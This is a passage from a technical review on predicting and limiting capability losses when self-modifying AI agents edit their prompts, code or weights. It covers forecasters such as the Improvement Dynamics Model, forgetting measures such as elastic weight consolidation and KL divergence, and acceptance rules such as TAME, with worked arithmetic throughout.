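The agent's forecasts of fixes were about five times as good as random guesses, and its forecasts of losses were about twice as good. In total, it gave 43 warnings, five of them correct, and missed 40 other losses.

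The agent has more information when it forecasts a fix than when it forecasts a loss. It has just read a report on why particular tasks failed, and it wrote the edit to solve them. To forecast a loss, it has to imagine how the edit might break any of the dozens of tasks it currently solves.

### A fairer comparison with guessing

The random guesses in the AHE comparison seem to cover all 89 tasks, because the 45 losses in nine rounds are 5.6% of 9 × 89 = 801 results, which matches the reported baseline. But an agent can only fix a task that it sometimes fails and lose one that it sometimes passes, and it knows from the last round which tasks these are.

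Suppose that in a typical round 30 tasks could improve and 70 could get worse, counting tasks with one success in two runs in both groups. The reported baselines imply about 52 fixes over the nine rounds, or 5.8 per round, so a random guess among the 30 candidates for a fix would be right 19% of the time. A random guess among the 70 candidates for a loss would be right 7% of the time. AHE's precision would then be about 1.7 times that of random guessing for fixes and 1.6 times for losses, so most of its fivefold advantage in predicting fixes would come from knowing which tasks were failing.

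The remaining skill at forecasting fixes is probably real. The agent predicted about 85 fixes and got about 28 right, compared with about 16 expected from guessing among the failing tasks. For losses, it got five right, compared with about three expected from guessing, and luck alone would produce five or more nearly one time in five. These figures depend on the assumed 30 and 70, but reasonable alternatives give similar results.

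*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for DGM, the system that rewrites its own code. DGM usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random and asks a language model to read the log and propose an improvement. If the diagnosis shaped the edit, the edit should fix that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Of 145 edits to coding agents, 12 fixed the chosen task, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice made no difference.

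DGM's instructions call for general improvements, which may explain part of this result. In a separate experiment by He, small models revised their own instructions. Qwen3-4B fixed the target task 20 percentage points more often when given feedback on that task than when given feedback on another task in the same category. How often an edit fixes its target task therefore varies between systems, and an engineer should measure this rate before trusting a list of expected fixes.

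### Losses that no forecast could name

Some of AHE's 45 losses must have been due to chance, and no one can forecast those by reading the edit. Two runs per task are too few to identify them, but other results suggest how many there might be. The starting Codex agent that Wang and colleagues tested, using the same model and the same 89 tasks, solved 80 tasks at least once in eight runs but only 62 in an average run. It therefore failed about 18 tasks per run that it could solve. If AHE's agents varied as much from run to run, chance could easily account for several losses in every round.

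He's figures suggest a smaller share. A typical DGM edit fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. He estimates that retesting an unchanged agent would move its score by about 3.3 percentage points (one standard deviation), or 1.9 tasks. When an agent has not changed, the expected number of chance losses is half the variance of its net change, so

chance losses ≈ 1.9² / 2 ≈ 1.8 tasks,

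or about a third of the six. The estimate comes from a run in which the agents solved only about 20% of their tasks, and better agents may have more tasks that they solve some of the time.

If a third of AHE's losses were due to chance and all five correct warnings concerned real losses, the agent foresaw 5 of the 30 real losses, or 17%. If two thirds were due to chance, it foresaw 5 of 15, or 33%. Chance can explain much of the low recall, but in either case the agent would have missed most of the real losses.

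Chance does less to explain the low precision. Of the 43 tasks the agent warned about, 38 were not lost, and chance losses could only have made some wrong warnings look right. A few of the 38 warnings may still have been partly right, because an edit can weaken an ability without causing a visible loss. A task whose success rate falls from 100% to 50% still has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two runs. To measure the forecasts' accuracy, an engineer would have to run the old and new versions several times on the tasks the agent named and on a random sample of the others.

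### The Improvement Dynamics Model

AHE checks its forecasts after the edit is in place. Xie and colleagues instead use forecasts while there is still time to improve the edit. Their Improvement Dynamics Model (IDM) is a program that asks a language model how a proposed edit will affect each task. They added it to the Hyperagents loop. On coding tasks, each round works as follows:

1. The meta agent drafts an edit to the parent version.
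2. The IDM reads the draft, the parent's code and results, and the records of earlier edits. For each task, it gives the probability of four outcomes: the new version solves the task, submits a patch that fails the tests, does not finish, or finishes without a patch.
3. The average probability of success is the predicted score. The loop corrects it by subtracting the IDM's average error on past edits.
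4. If the corrected score is below the parent's actual score, the meta agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise the draft. The IDM then makes a new forecast for the final edit.
5. The loop tests the new version, whatever the forecast.

Suppose the parent scored 0.40 and the IDM predicts a score of 0.45, but the IDM's past predictions have been too high by 0.10 on average. The corrected prediction is 0.35, which is below the parent's score, so the meta agent has to reconsider.

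Predicting the type of failure helps the meta agent find the cause. In one round, a draft left instruction text outside its quotation marks, which broke the program. The meta agent had noticed the damage but ran out of tool calls before repairing it. The IDM gave every task an 88% chance of not finishing, which triggered a revision. The meta agent then repaired the text, and the new version solved 11 tasks. A syntax check would also have caught this fault, with less computation.

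### Scoring probabilities with Brier loss

Precision and recall work for lists of named tasks, but a probability needs a score that depends on how confident the forecast was. Xie and colleagues use the Brier loss. For a single task it is

Σ (p − o)²,

summed over the possible outcomes, where p is the forecast probability of an outcome and o is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely confident wrong one scores 2. Giving each of the four coding outcomes a probability of 25% always scores 0.75.

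In one case, the new version submitted a patch that failed its tests. An early IDM had given success a probability of 57% and failed tests 34%. Leaving out the two unlikely outcomes, which add less than 0.01, its loss is

0.57² + (0.34 − 1)² ≈ 0.76.

An updated IDM gave 32% and 58% for the same edit, so its loss is 0.32² + (0.58 − 1)² ≈ 0.28.

The loop uses this score to improve the IDM. Every five rounds, the meta agent studies past errors and rewrites the IDM's code and instructions. The new version then forecasts the results of the next five edits, using only information available before they are tested, while the old version stays in use. The new version replaces the old one only if its Brier loss is lower and its predictions of the overall score are at least as accurate, after removing each version's average bias. The five edits come after the rewrite, so the new version cannot do well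 by memorising their results.

On coding tasks, the rewritten forecaster had a lower loss in 19 of 28 comparisons. Chance alone would produce 19 or more about 4% of the time, although comparisons within a run are not fully independent. One update reduced the IDM's loss on new edits only slightly, from 0.617 to 0.595, by having it calculate how often past versions had solved each task and use that rate as a starting point.

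Xie and colleagues also tested how much the forecasts depend on the edit. For 15 edits from runs that combined paper review with designing rewards for a simulated robot, they compared normal forecasts with forecasts made with the edit hidden. Including the edit reduced the prediction loss by 16%. The edit therefore helps, but the IDM can make most of its forecast from the parent's code and past results. Many tasks have the same outcome before and after an edit, and a forecaster can predict these without understanding the edit.

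### Better agents, for reasons that are less clear

The agents improved faster with the IDM. Xie and colleagues recorded the best score found so far and averaged it over 40 rounds of coding. The median of this average over five runs was 0.306 with the IDM and 0.210 for Hyperagents alone. With the same number of tokens, the IDM's advantage shrank to 10.9%. On 166 coding tasks not used in the modification, the agents selected with the IDM solved about 22 more than the initial agent, compared with nine more for Hyperagents alone.

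Part of this gain comes from giving the meta agent a second look at its draft, which it can have without any forecast. Xie and colleagues compared five arrangements, using ten coding tasks that every new version attempted:

| Arrangement | Average share of the ten tasks solved | New versions that solved at least four | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents, no second look | 17.0% | 5.0% | 49 million |
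| Second look at every draft, no forecast | 29.3% | 35.0% | 139 million |
| Second look at every draft, with forecast | 36.5% | 57.5% | 208 million |
| Second look when the forecast is poor, IDM never updated | 28.3% | 30.0% | 135 million |
| Second look when the forecast is poor, IDM updated | 29.5% | 45.0% | 170 million |

A second look without a forecast raised the average share from 17.0% to 29.3%, almost as high as the standard method in the last row. When the meta agent reconsidered every draft, adding the forecast raised the share by another seven points, which suggests that the forecasts contain useful information. But the results varied a lot between runs. On the best score averaged over 40 rounds, the standard method was 4.4 points ahead of the second look without forecasts, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 9.3. The forecasts may well help, but five runs are too few to be sure.

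Xie and colleagues also reused an IDM that had developed on paper review and robotics. They paired it with untrained task and meta agents in a system that learns to grade answers to Olympiad maths problems. After 40 rounds, the median accuracy on 100 new tasks was four points higher than with a fresh IDM and eight points higher than with Hyperagents alone. The old IDM's instructions included general advice, such as starting from the parent's result on each task and adjusting it for the edit. They transferred only one IDM, so the result does not show how often a transfer would work.

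### Overall accuracy can hide missed losses

Xie and colleagues do not report how well the IDM forecasts which tasks an edit will break. Their Brier loss averages over all tasks, including those that failed both before and after the edit, so a forecaster can get a good average without predicting any of the breakages.

Take a parent that solves 20 of 60 tasks, and an edit that fixes four tasks and breaks four. To keep the arithmetic simple, each task has only two outcomes. A forecaster that never reads the edit gives every task a 90% chance of keeping its old result. It is right about 52 tasks, each with a loss of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and wrong about eight, each with a loss of 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62:

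(52 × 0.02 + 8 × 1.62) / 60 ≈ 0.23.

This is less than half the 0.50 it would score by always saying 50%, so the forecaster looks skilful. On the 20 tasks the parent could solve, however, its loss is

(16 × 0.02 + 4 × 1.62) / 20 = 0.34.

Giving all 20 tasks the same 20% chance of breaking would score 0.32. The forecaster cannot tell which tasks are more likely to break, and the overall score does not show this.

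An engineer who wants to forecast regressions should therefore calculate the Brier loss separately for tasks the parent could solve, and compare it with the loss of a forecast that gives all of those tasks the same probability. The IDM's records would allow this, since they contain each parent's results and each forecast.

### Which users of an interface a change will break

*Software World Models* (Su, Hu et al., 2026) directly measures skill at forecasting breakage, though for ordinary software. It studies changes to an interface that other programs use, such as a library function or a database column. The change passes the edited program's own tests but may break some of the programs that use the interface. A dependency graph shows which programs could be affected, but some of them will tolerate the change. The graph may also miss a connection, for example when one service reads another's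 database directly.

To collect training data, the researchers repeatedly restored a software system to a known state, applied one change and recorded which users broke. They then trained a small language model to predict the broken users from the change and the dependency graph. They scored it by F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The predicted fixes in the invented AHE round have a precision of 33% and a recall of 50%, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The model averaged an F1 of 0.571 on 90 changes to artificial systems that it had not seen in training. Marking every user connected to the change in the graph gave an F1 of 0.431.

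The graph did better than the language model when it contained the relevant connection, but worse when the connection was missing, with an F1 of 0.189 against the model's 0.304. A dependency record and a learned forecast can therefore complement each other. The language model may not be essential, since a simple statistical model trained on features of the change and the graph had the highest overall F1.

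Forecasts were much worse for hidden connections between real libraries. Of 984 changes to libraries kept out of training, 137 caused a break that the graph missed. The model's F1 on these was 0.198, compared with 0.137 for the graph. Telling the model how each user called the changed function had raised its F1 from 0.142 to 0.198. An agent's forecaster might likewise benefit from seeing how a task used the edited skill, as well as knowing that it did.

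*ANTE* (2026) teaches a coding agent to write down whether a check will pass before running it, so that the result can confirm or refute the forecast. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity while it worked on a program. The classifiers could detect whether the current code introduced regressions, and they predicted the outcome of future edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. This suggests that a model's internal activity may contain warnings missing from its written forecasts. Neither method has yet been shown to identify which tasks an agent will lose the ability to do after editing itself.

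### When a check is worth its price

Su and colleagues also asked when a forecast can replace a test. Before releasing a change, an agent can update a user so that it will keep working, run a check to see whether it would break, or do nothing. In their scoring, a broken user costs 0.25, an update costs 0.05, and a check costs 0.01 or 0.02. If β is the forecast probability that the user breaks, then checking first and updating only if necessary has an expected cost of

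price of check + 0.05β.

Updating without a check incurs a loss of 0.05, and doing nothing incurs an average loss of 0.25β. If a check adds a loss of 0.01, checking first has the lowest expected loss when β is between 5% and 80%. Below 5%, the agent should leave the user unchanged, and above 80%, it should update the user without checking.

This rule is only as good as the probabilities. On 40 tasks, Su and colleagues compared several plans by starting from a score of 1 and subtracting all the costs, including 0.05 for releasing the change:

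| Plan | Score with checks at 0.01 | Score with checks at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Update every user the graph marks | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Update users according to the forecasts | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Use the forecasts, and check where they are unsure | 0.764 | 0.760 |
| Check every user | 0.826 | 0.780 |

Checking everything did best at both penalties per check. The agent made about 4.6 checks per task under that plan, so the plan's advantage over forecasts alone would disappear at a penalty of about 0.025 per check, a tenth of the penalty for a broken user. Forecasts may therefore be a reasonable substitute when tests take a lot of resources and failures are easy to repair.

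The agent could also run a trial of the whole system, which reveals every break at once but carries a penalty of 0.05. Running a trial every time scored 0.823. Running one only when the forecasts suggested a need reduced the average trial penalty from 0.050 to 0.010, but the score was again 0.823 because losses from broken users or unnecessary updates offset the reduction.

### Ordering tests and skipping them

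The safest use of a forecast is to decide which tests to run first, because a wrong forecast then wastes only time. So far the benefit for finding losses looks small. If AHE had first tested the tasks its agent warned about, it would have found 11% of the losses in the first 5% of the tests, compared with about 5% in a random order.

Forecasts of fixes are probably more useful for saving tests. An engineer can start with the tasks an edit is supposed to fix and drop the edit if none of them improves over a few runs. This avoids running the rest of the suite without any risk of adopting a harmful edit. The engineer may sometimes drop a good edit, since edits also fix tasks that the forecast left out. A forecast can also prompt a revision before any tests are run, as in the IDM, and the engineer loses little if the forecast is wrong.

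The evidence does not support skipping tests on an edit the system is about to adopt. If AHE had rerun only the tasks its agent warned about, it would have missed 40 of 45 losses. Xie and colleagues test every new version whatever the IDM predicts, and they report no figures on losses that could justify skipping those tests. Checking everything was better at both prices tested in the study of interface changes.

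Recording the forecasts while still running every test would give better evidence. Suppose that, over many edits, a forecaster marks 300 tasks as safe that passed on the old version, and all 300 pass again on the new one. If the true rate of loss were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the rate is probably lower. An engineer could then consider testing tasks marked safe less often. A single loss would weaken the case for doing so, and the record would apply only to the kinds of edit it contains.

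## Predicting losses when the model's weights change

Someone reading a prompt edit can at least see which instruction changed, but a weight update may consist of millions of tiny numerical adjustments, and no one can tell their effect by reading them. A dependency record does not help either, because an ordinary neural network uses the same weights for every task. Researchers have instead looked for measurable signs of damage in the update itself or in the effects of similar past updates.

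### Why the direction of an update matters

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones. Let L(θ) be the average loss on the old tasks for a model with weights θ. For a small change Δ in the weights,

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss in each direction. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives, gives its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. Yu and colleagues assume that earlier training has brought the old tasks to a minimum, where the slope is zero and the middle term vanishes. One training step on a new task changes the weights by Δ = −ηg, where g is the gradient of the new task's loss and η is the step size. Substituting this gives

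rise in old-task loss ≈ (η²/2) gᵀHg.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the old-task loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. With a step size of 0.1, three possible new tasks have these effects:

| Gradient of the new task | gᵀHg | Rise in old-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the steep direction | 100 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8), in between | 36.64 | 0.18 |
| (0, 1), the flat direction | 1 | 0.005 |

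All three steps are the same length, and each lowers the new task's loss by about 0.1. But the step in the steep direction does a hundred times as much damage as the one in the flat direction. Doubling a step's length quadruples the damage.

This result concerns the average loss over old tasks, which can hide a decline on one task just as an average score can. At the minimum of the average loss, the slopes for the individual tasks cancel out, but they need not each be zero. If two old tasks have slopes of +2 and −2 in the direction of the last update in the table, one task's loss rises by about 0.2 and the other's falls by about 0.2, while the average rises by only 0.005.

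### Elastic weight consolidation

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to compute. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps just one number per weight. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, calculate it as

Fᵢ = (1/c) Σ (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²,

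summed over old examples x with correct answers y, where c is a scaling constant. Fᵢ is large if a small change to weight i would strongly affect the probability of the correct answers. These numbers are the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, and they approximate the diagonal of H when the model's predicted probabilities match the data. While the model trains on the new task, the method adds a penalty to the loss:

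(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

Weights that matter to the old tasks then tend to stay put, and the others can move.

If a new task has gradient (1, 1) in the two-weight model, an ordinary step moves both weights by 0.1, which lowers the new task's loss by about 0.2 and raises the old tasks' loss by 0.505. With λ = 10 and F = (100, 1), the best step moves each weight by 1/(λFᵢ), or 0.001 and 0.1. This step lowers the new task's loss by 0.101, about half as much, but raises the old tasks' loss by only 0.005, a hundredth as much.

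Yu and colleagues derive a limit on the damage that shrinks with the square of λ. The limit holds only if the penalty is large enough in every direction to which the old tasks are sensitive. A penalty with one number per weight may fail this condition, because changing two weights can have little effect separately but a large effect together. The penalty may not protect an ability that none of the old examples use.

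The derivation also fails when the loss on the old tasks is not at a minimum. With a slope of 0.5 in the flat direction, a step of 0.1 changes that loss by 0.05, ten times the effect of the curvature. The step can raise or lower the loss. Long training runs are also a problem because the curvature changes as the weights move far.

The penalty still has some practical value. When Schumann and colleagues retrained text classifiers on additional data, the penalty reduced the number of lost examples. Averaging the old and new weights worked better, reducing that number by up to a factor of three at the same accuracy.

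### How far local predictions reach

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested whether measurements around a model's current weights can predict what it will forget. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on new facts and tracked 64 old ones. A fact's margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer, so the model has forgotten the fact when the margin drops below zero. In a reference run, they nudged the weights in eight directions at various points and measured how each margin changed.

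The responses predicted the effects of further small weight changes almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of actual forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one used to check the predictions.

They had more success in identifying facts that were probably safe. Let *a* be the smallest distance between a fact's margin and a boundary just above zero during the reference run. Let *R* be the most that the margin could shift because the measured responses themselves change as training proceeds. If *a* is larger than *R*, and the linear approximation holds, the chance that the margin reaches the boundary is at most

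exp(−(a − R)² / [2(V + c(a − R)/3)]),

where *V* estimates the variance caused by the random order of the training examples, and *c* is the most that one step can move the margin. With a = 0.8, R = 0.3, V = 0.02 and c = 0.05, the limit is about 1.2%. If *R* were 0.9, the method could guarantee nothing.

This limit held in all 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. A simpler version that ignores *R* failed in 14 of them, and for all 34 facts on which it failed, *R* was at least as large as *a*. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the results. They then ran two preregistered studies with 43 new combinations, and the full version held in all of them. The simpler version failed on only three facts in these studies, so the explanation for its failures has had little independent testing.

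The method assesses each fact separately, but it can identify only the facts that are safe. It can't predict which facts the model will lose, because most of those with *R* above *a* also survived. It also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the run's length, and most of these runs lasted only 40 steps. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, the responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps.

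### Learning from what earlier updates damaged

A system that has updated its weights many times has a record of what each update broke. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, trained forecasting models on such a record. They corrected one wrong answer at a time in three small language models and noted which of 3,600 older examples each correction broke. It was often hard to explain why a correction broke a particular example. Correcting one model's answer to a question about public relations, for instance, made it stop labelling two questions about losing weight as duplicates.

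The best forecaster learned to compare the corrected example with each old one, and also used how often earlier corrections had broken that old example. The table compares it with a simple rule that flags the old examples that earlier corrections broke most often. Both have F1 scores measured on corrections held out from both methods.

| Model and weights trained | Flag fragile examples | Learned comparison |
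|---|---|---|
| BART0, all weights | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, a small set of added weights | 0.41 | 0.43 |

For the two FLAN-T5 models, most of the forecaster's skill comes from identifying examples that are fragile regardless of the correction. On BART0, the learned comparison scored only 0.50 when the corrections came from unfamiliar kinds of task, while the simple rule scored 0.46. As the model received more corrections in a row, the forecasters missed a growing share of the losses.

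Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, moved from single corrections to whole tasks. They trained copies of a model on 85 different tasks and measured the damage to about 140,000 older documents. This gives a table with a row for each task and a column for each document. If some tasks simply do more damage and some documents are more fragile, each entry is roughly a product:

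damage to document *j* from task *i* ≈ αᵢ × βⱼ.

For two versions of the OLMo model, this formula explained more than half of the variation, and with two more products of the same form, it explained at least 69%. Newer models had more complicated patterns.

To predict the effects of a new update, the method tests the updated model on 30 old examples and uses the results to estimate the change in loss on the others, much as a film service predicts a user's ratings from the few they have given. If past updates have raised one document's loss three times as much as another's, and the new update raises the second document's loss by 0.2, the formula predicts a rise of 0.6 for the first.

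On new tasks similar to those in the table, the best version identified broken examples with an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.06 for random guessing. On less similar tasks, the best F1 was 0.44. The method identifies individual examples, so an engineer can group them by capability. It can reduce the number of tests needed, but it can't predict an update's losses before training begins because it needs results from a model already training on the new task.

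Similarity between the new task and an old example barely predicted the damage to that example. Jin and Ren tried four measures of similarity, and none had a correlation above 0.1 with the actual damage. One was the first-order term from the derivation above, calculated from the example's gradient and the actual weight change from training. Its correlation was −0.003, which is further evidence that local approximations are of little use for predicting the effects of a full training run.

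### Divergence from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a single number that tracks the total amount of forgetting. They settled on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities π have moved from the original ones π₀:

KL = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)],

summed over possible answers y and averaged over inputs from the new task. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives each half the time. A new model that gives them 80% and 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.22, and one that gives them 99% and 1% of the time has a divergence of 1.61. Both are always right, but by this measure the second has probably forgotten more.

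Their main test used a small network trained to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change, weighted by Fisher importance as in elastic weight consolidation, explained only 58%. In language models with three billion parameters, trained on maths, science or tool use, divergence explained 71%.

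Experiments on the small network also gave some evidence that divergence is more than a by-product of forgetting. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, usually caused less divergence and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on supplied answers. But when Shenfeld and colleagues supplied the correct answers that required the least divergence, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

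These percentages describe how well a curve fits the data used to draw it, and they may be lower for unseen updates. Later results are weaker. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate relationship on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six data points each. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) nevertheless assumes the relationship in its theory. Divergence is easy to measure and needs no old tests, so it is a reasonable warning sign, but a low value is not enough to clear an update.

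### Which capabilities tend to suffer

Divergence also gives one number for the whole update, but an update can damage some capabilities much more than others. *Updating Parametric Knowledge* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on invented news articles. The table shows the model's scores at three stages. Post-training turns a basic text predictor into an assistant.

| Ability | Before post-training | After post-training | After the news articles |
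|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Maths | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Coding | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Reasoning about stories | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |

The model lost most where post-training had helped most, which suggests that abilities learned late are the most fragile. An engineer could use this pattern to decide what to test first, but not to predict how large a loss will be. For example, another model, Qwen3-8B, had gained 53 points in maths from post-training, but it lost only eight of them after training on the news articles and none after training on biomedical documents.

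The contents of the training data also help predict what a model will lose. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model already knew the correct codes for 43 terms from a catalogue of gene functions. When it was fine-tuned on some of these codes along with others, the known terms included in the training set were 90% less likely to degrade than those left out. The sample is small, but the result supports including examples of important old abilities in each update.

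The broadest survey of what models forget comes from Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared almost 30 trained models with their starting points on 12 benchmarks, question by question. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so a model could get one right by luck and wrong the next time without having forgotten anything. If a model has accuracy *A* on questions with *k* options and guesses whenever it does not know the answer, its lucky guesses make up (1 − A)/(k − 1) of all questions. Harmon and colleagues multiply this by the new model's error rate and subtract the result from the share of lost questions:

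corrected forgetting = lost share − [(1 − A_old)/(k − 1)] × (1 − A_new).

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 10% of questions lost and none gained. The correction is (0.2/3) × 0.3 = 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which does not match its own formula.)

The correction is probably too small in most cases. It assumes that the new model does as well on questions the old model got right by guessing as it does on the rest, but a model that still does not know the answers has to guess again. An unchanged model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the other 40% has an accuracy of 70%. On a second run, it will appear to lose 0.4 × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5% of the questions. The formula subtracts only 3%, so the remaining 4.5% would wrongly count as forgetting.

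With that caution, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused the largest losses in general knowledge and in culture, a category with only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations. It also produced large gains in maths. Training on small sets of worked reasoning changed little, and no single factor explained the results with large sets. Larger models generally forgot less.

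These findings show which kinds of ability were lost in past updates, but the researchers did not test whether they predict losses from new ones. The categories are also incomplete. *CapTrack* (2026) points out that most studies of forgetting cover only a small fraction of a model's capabilities and focus on factual knowledge. A self-modifying agent also depends on abilities such as calling tools correctly, which multiple-choice questions do not test.

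Some of the apparent forgetting was a formatting problem. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put the answer to an ordinary question inside a program, where the grader could not find it. When Harmon and colleagues added a few worked examples to the prompt, these models seemed to have forgotten much less. An engineer who finds a loss after a weight update should therefore try the old tasks with a different prompt before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

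## Accepting, repairing or undoing a change

Forecasts and tests both inform the decision whether to replace the current version with the changed one. That decision follows an acceptance rule, which sets how much loss is acceptable and which earlier version to compare against. If an edit passes but still does harm, an engineer has to find and undo it.

### Four kinds of acceptance rule

Suppose an engineer tests an agent on 300 tasks, 100 for each of three capabilities, so that each task is worth one point of a capability's score. The table shows how four rules would treat four edits. The tolerance rule requires a higher average and no drop of more than five points in any capability. The weighted rule counts each lost task twice.

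| Edit | Gained | Lost | Largest fall in one capability | Higher average | No lost task | Five-point tolerance | Losses count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | None | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| B | 9 | 4 | 2 points | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| C | 9 | 6 | 2 points | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| D | 30 | 12 | 12 points | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |

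A rule that asks only for a higher average accepts all four edits, including D, which takes 12 points from a single capability.

Forbidding lost tasks, as PowerPlay does, leaves only A. Present-day agents lose a few tasks by chance on any large suite, so this rule would reject most harmless edits and often even an unchanged agent. It is best reserved for a short list of critical tasks that the agent passes almost every time.

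The tolerance rule blocks D but ignores turnover within a capability, so it treats B and C alike. The weighted rule separates them, because nine gains outweigh four losses counted double (8) but not six (12). However, it also accepts D, because 30 gains exceed a weighted loss of 24. The rule weights each loss the same however concentrated the losses are, so a large enough gain can outweigh the loss of a whole capability. An engineer who worries about both problems can require an edit to pass both rules.

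Schmidhuber's softer variants of PowerPlay also allow trade-offs. They add up the cost of solving every task so far and accept a new solver if the total falls by more than a set amount. The new solver may forget an old task if it can solve a new one or solves the remaining tasks more efficiently. For tasks with random outcomes, the total uses estimated average costs.

### How small tolerated losses add up

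Bio-creep, the build-up of small losses that each pass a test, can also affect one capability while the average rises. Suppose a rule requires a higher average and lets each capability fall by one point per round, measured against the previous version. Over 20 rounds, an agent with two capabilities could change like this:

| Round | Calendar | Code repair | Average | Calendar loss since the previous round | Calendar loss since the start |
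|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% | 55% | – | – |
| 1 | 79% | 33% | 56% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 78% | 36% | 57% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 10 | 70% | 60% | 65% | 1 point | 10 points |
| 20 | 60% | 90% | 75% | 1 point | 20 points |

Every edit stays within the tolerance, so the rule accepts all 20. If it compared each new version with the starting one, it would accept the first edit and reject the second.

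Hamm and Zhang prove that checking each version against the previous one does not by itself limit the total loss. The loss is limited only because each accepted edit must raise the average by a minimum amount, and the average cannot exceed 100%. In this example the average starts at 55% and must rise by at least one point each time, so the rule can accept at most 45 edits. A capability could lose one point in each, or 45 points in total. Requiring a five-point gain would allow only nine edits and a loss of nine points.

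The fixed reference for each capability can be its starting score or the best score it has reached. Using the best score also protects abilities gained during the run, but progress can stall because no later edit is allowed to reduce any gain.

### TAME: a limit for the whole run

Hamm and Zhang build the fixed reference into TAME, a general model of acceptance rules. Under TAME, a new version replaces the current one only if

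average of the new version − average of the current version ≥ τ, and

score of the new version in category c ≥ a_c − η, for every category c.

Here τ is the smallest gain in the average worth accepting, η is the tolerance, and a_c is the reference score for the category. With the starting score as the reference, no category's true score ever falls more than

η + 2ε

below its true starting level, where ε is the largest error in any measured score. Suppose a category truly starts at 60%, the tolerance is five points and measurements can be off by three. The test might put the starting score at 57%, so a new version would need to measure at least 52%, and its true score could then be as low as 49%. The loss is 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 points. It does not grow with the number of accepted edits, because the reference never moves. Using the best scores gives the same limit, counted from the highest level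 reached.

The size of ε depends on the amount of testing. With K categories, m versions under comparison, n tasks per category and an error probability δ for each decision, Hamm and Zhang use

ε = √(ln(2Km/δ) / (2n)).

For six categories, 300 decisions and a 5% chance of any failure during the run, this gives an ε of 25 points with 100 tasks per category, 7 points with 1,200 and 1.8 points with 20,000. With a five-point tolerance, the guaranteed limits on loss are about 55, 19 and 9 points. A guarantee against losing more than 55 points is close to useless. The strongest guarantee needs 20,000 fresh tasks per category at every decision, or 36 million in all. As with REUSE, one set can serve many decisions if the agent learns only whether each edit passed, but that set must be larger.

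The guarantee holds for any method of proposing edits. It assumes that the test tasks are independent, that the scoring method never changes, and that nobody writing the edit has seen the tasks. If the scoring can be wrong by up to β, the limit grows by 2β.

In simulations that met these conditions, none of the 608,743 accepted edits lowered the true average, and no category exceeded its limit. With 100 tasks per category, however, the rule accepted only one edit in 18,000 runs. With 1,200 tasks and moderate conflict between categories, the starting-score rule achieved 42% of the gain possible with perfect measurement, and 86% with 20,000 tasks.

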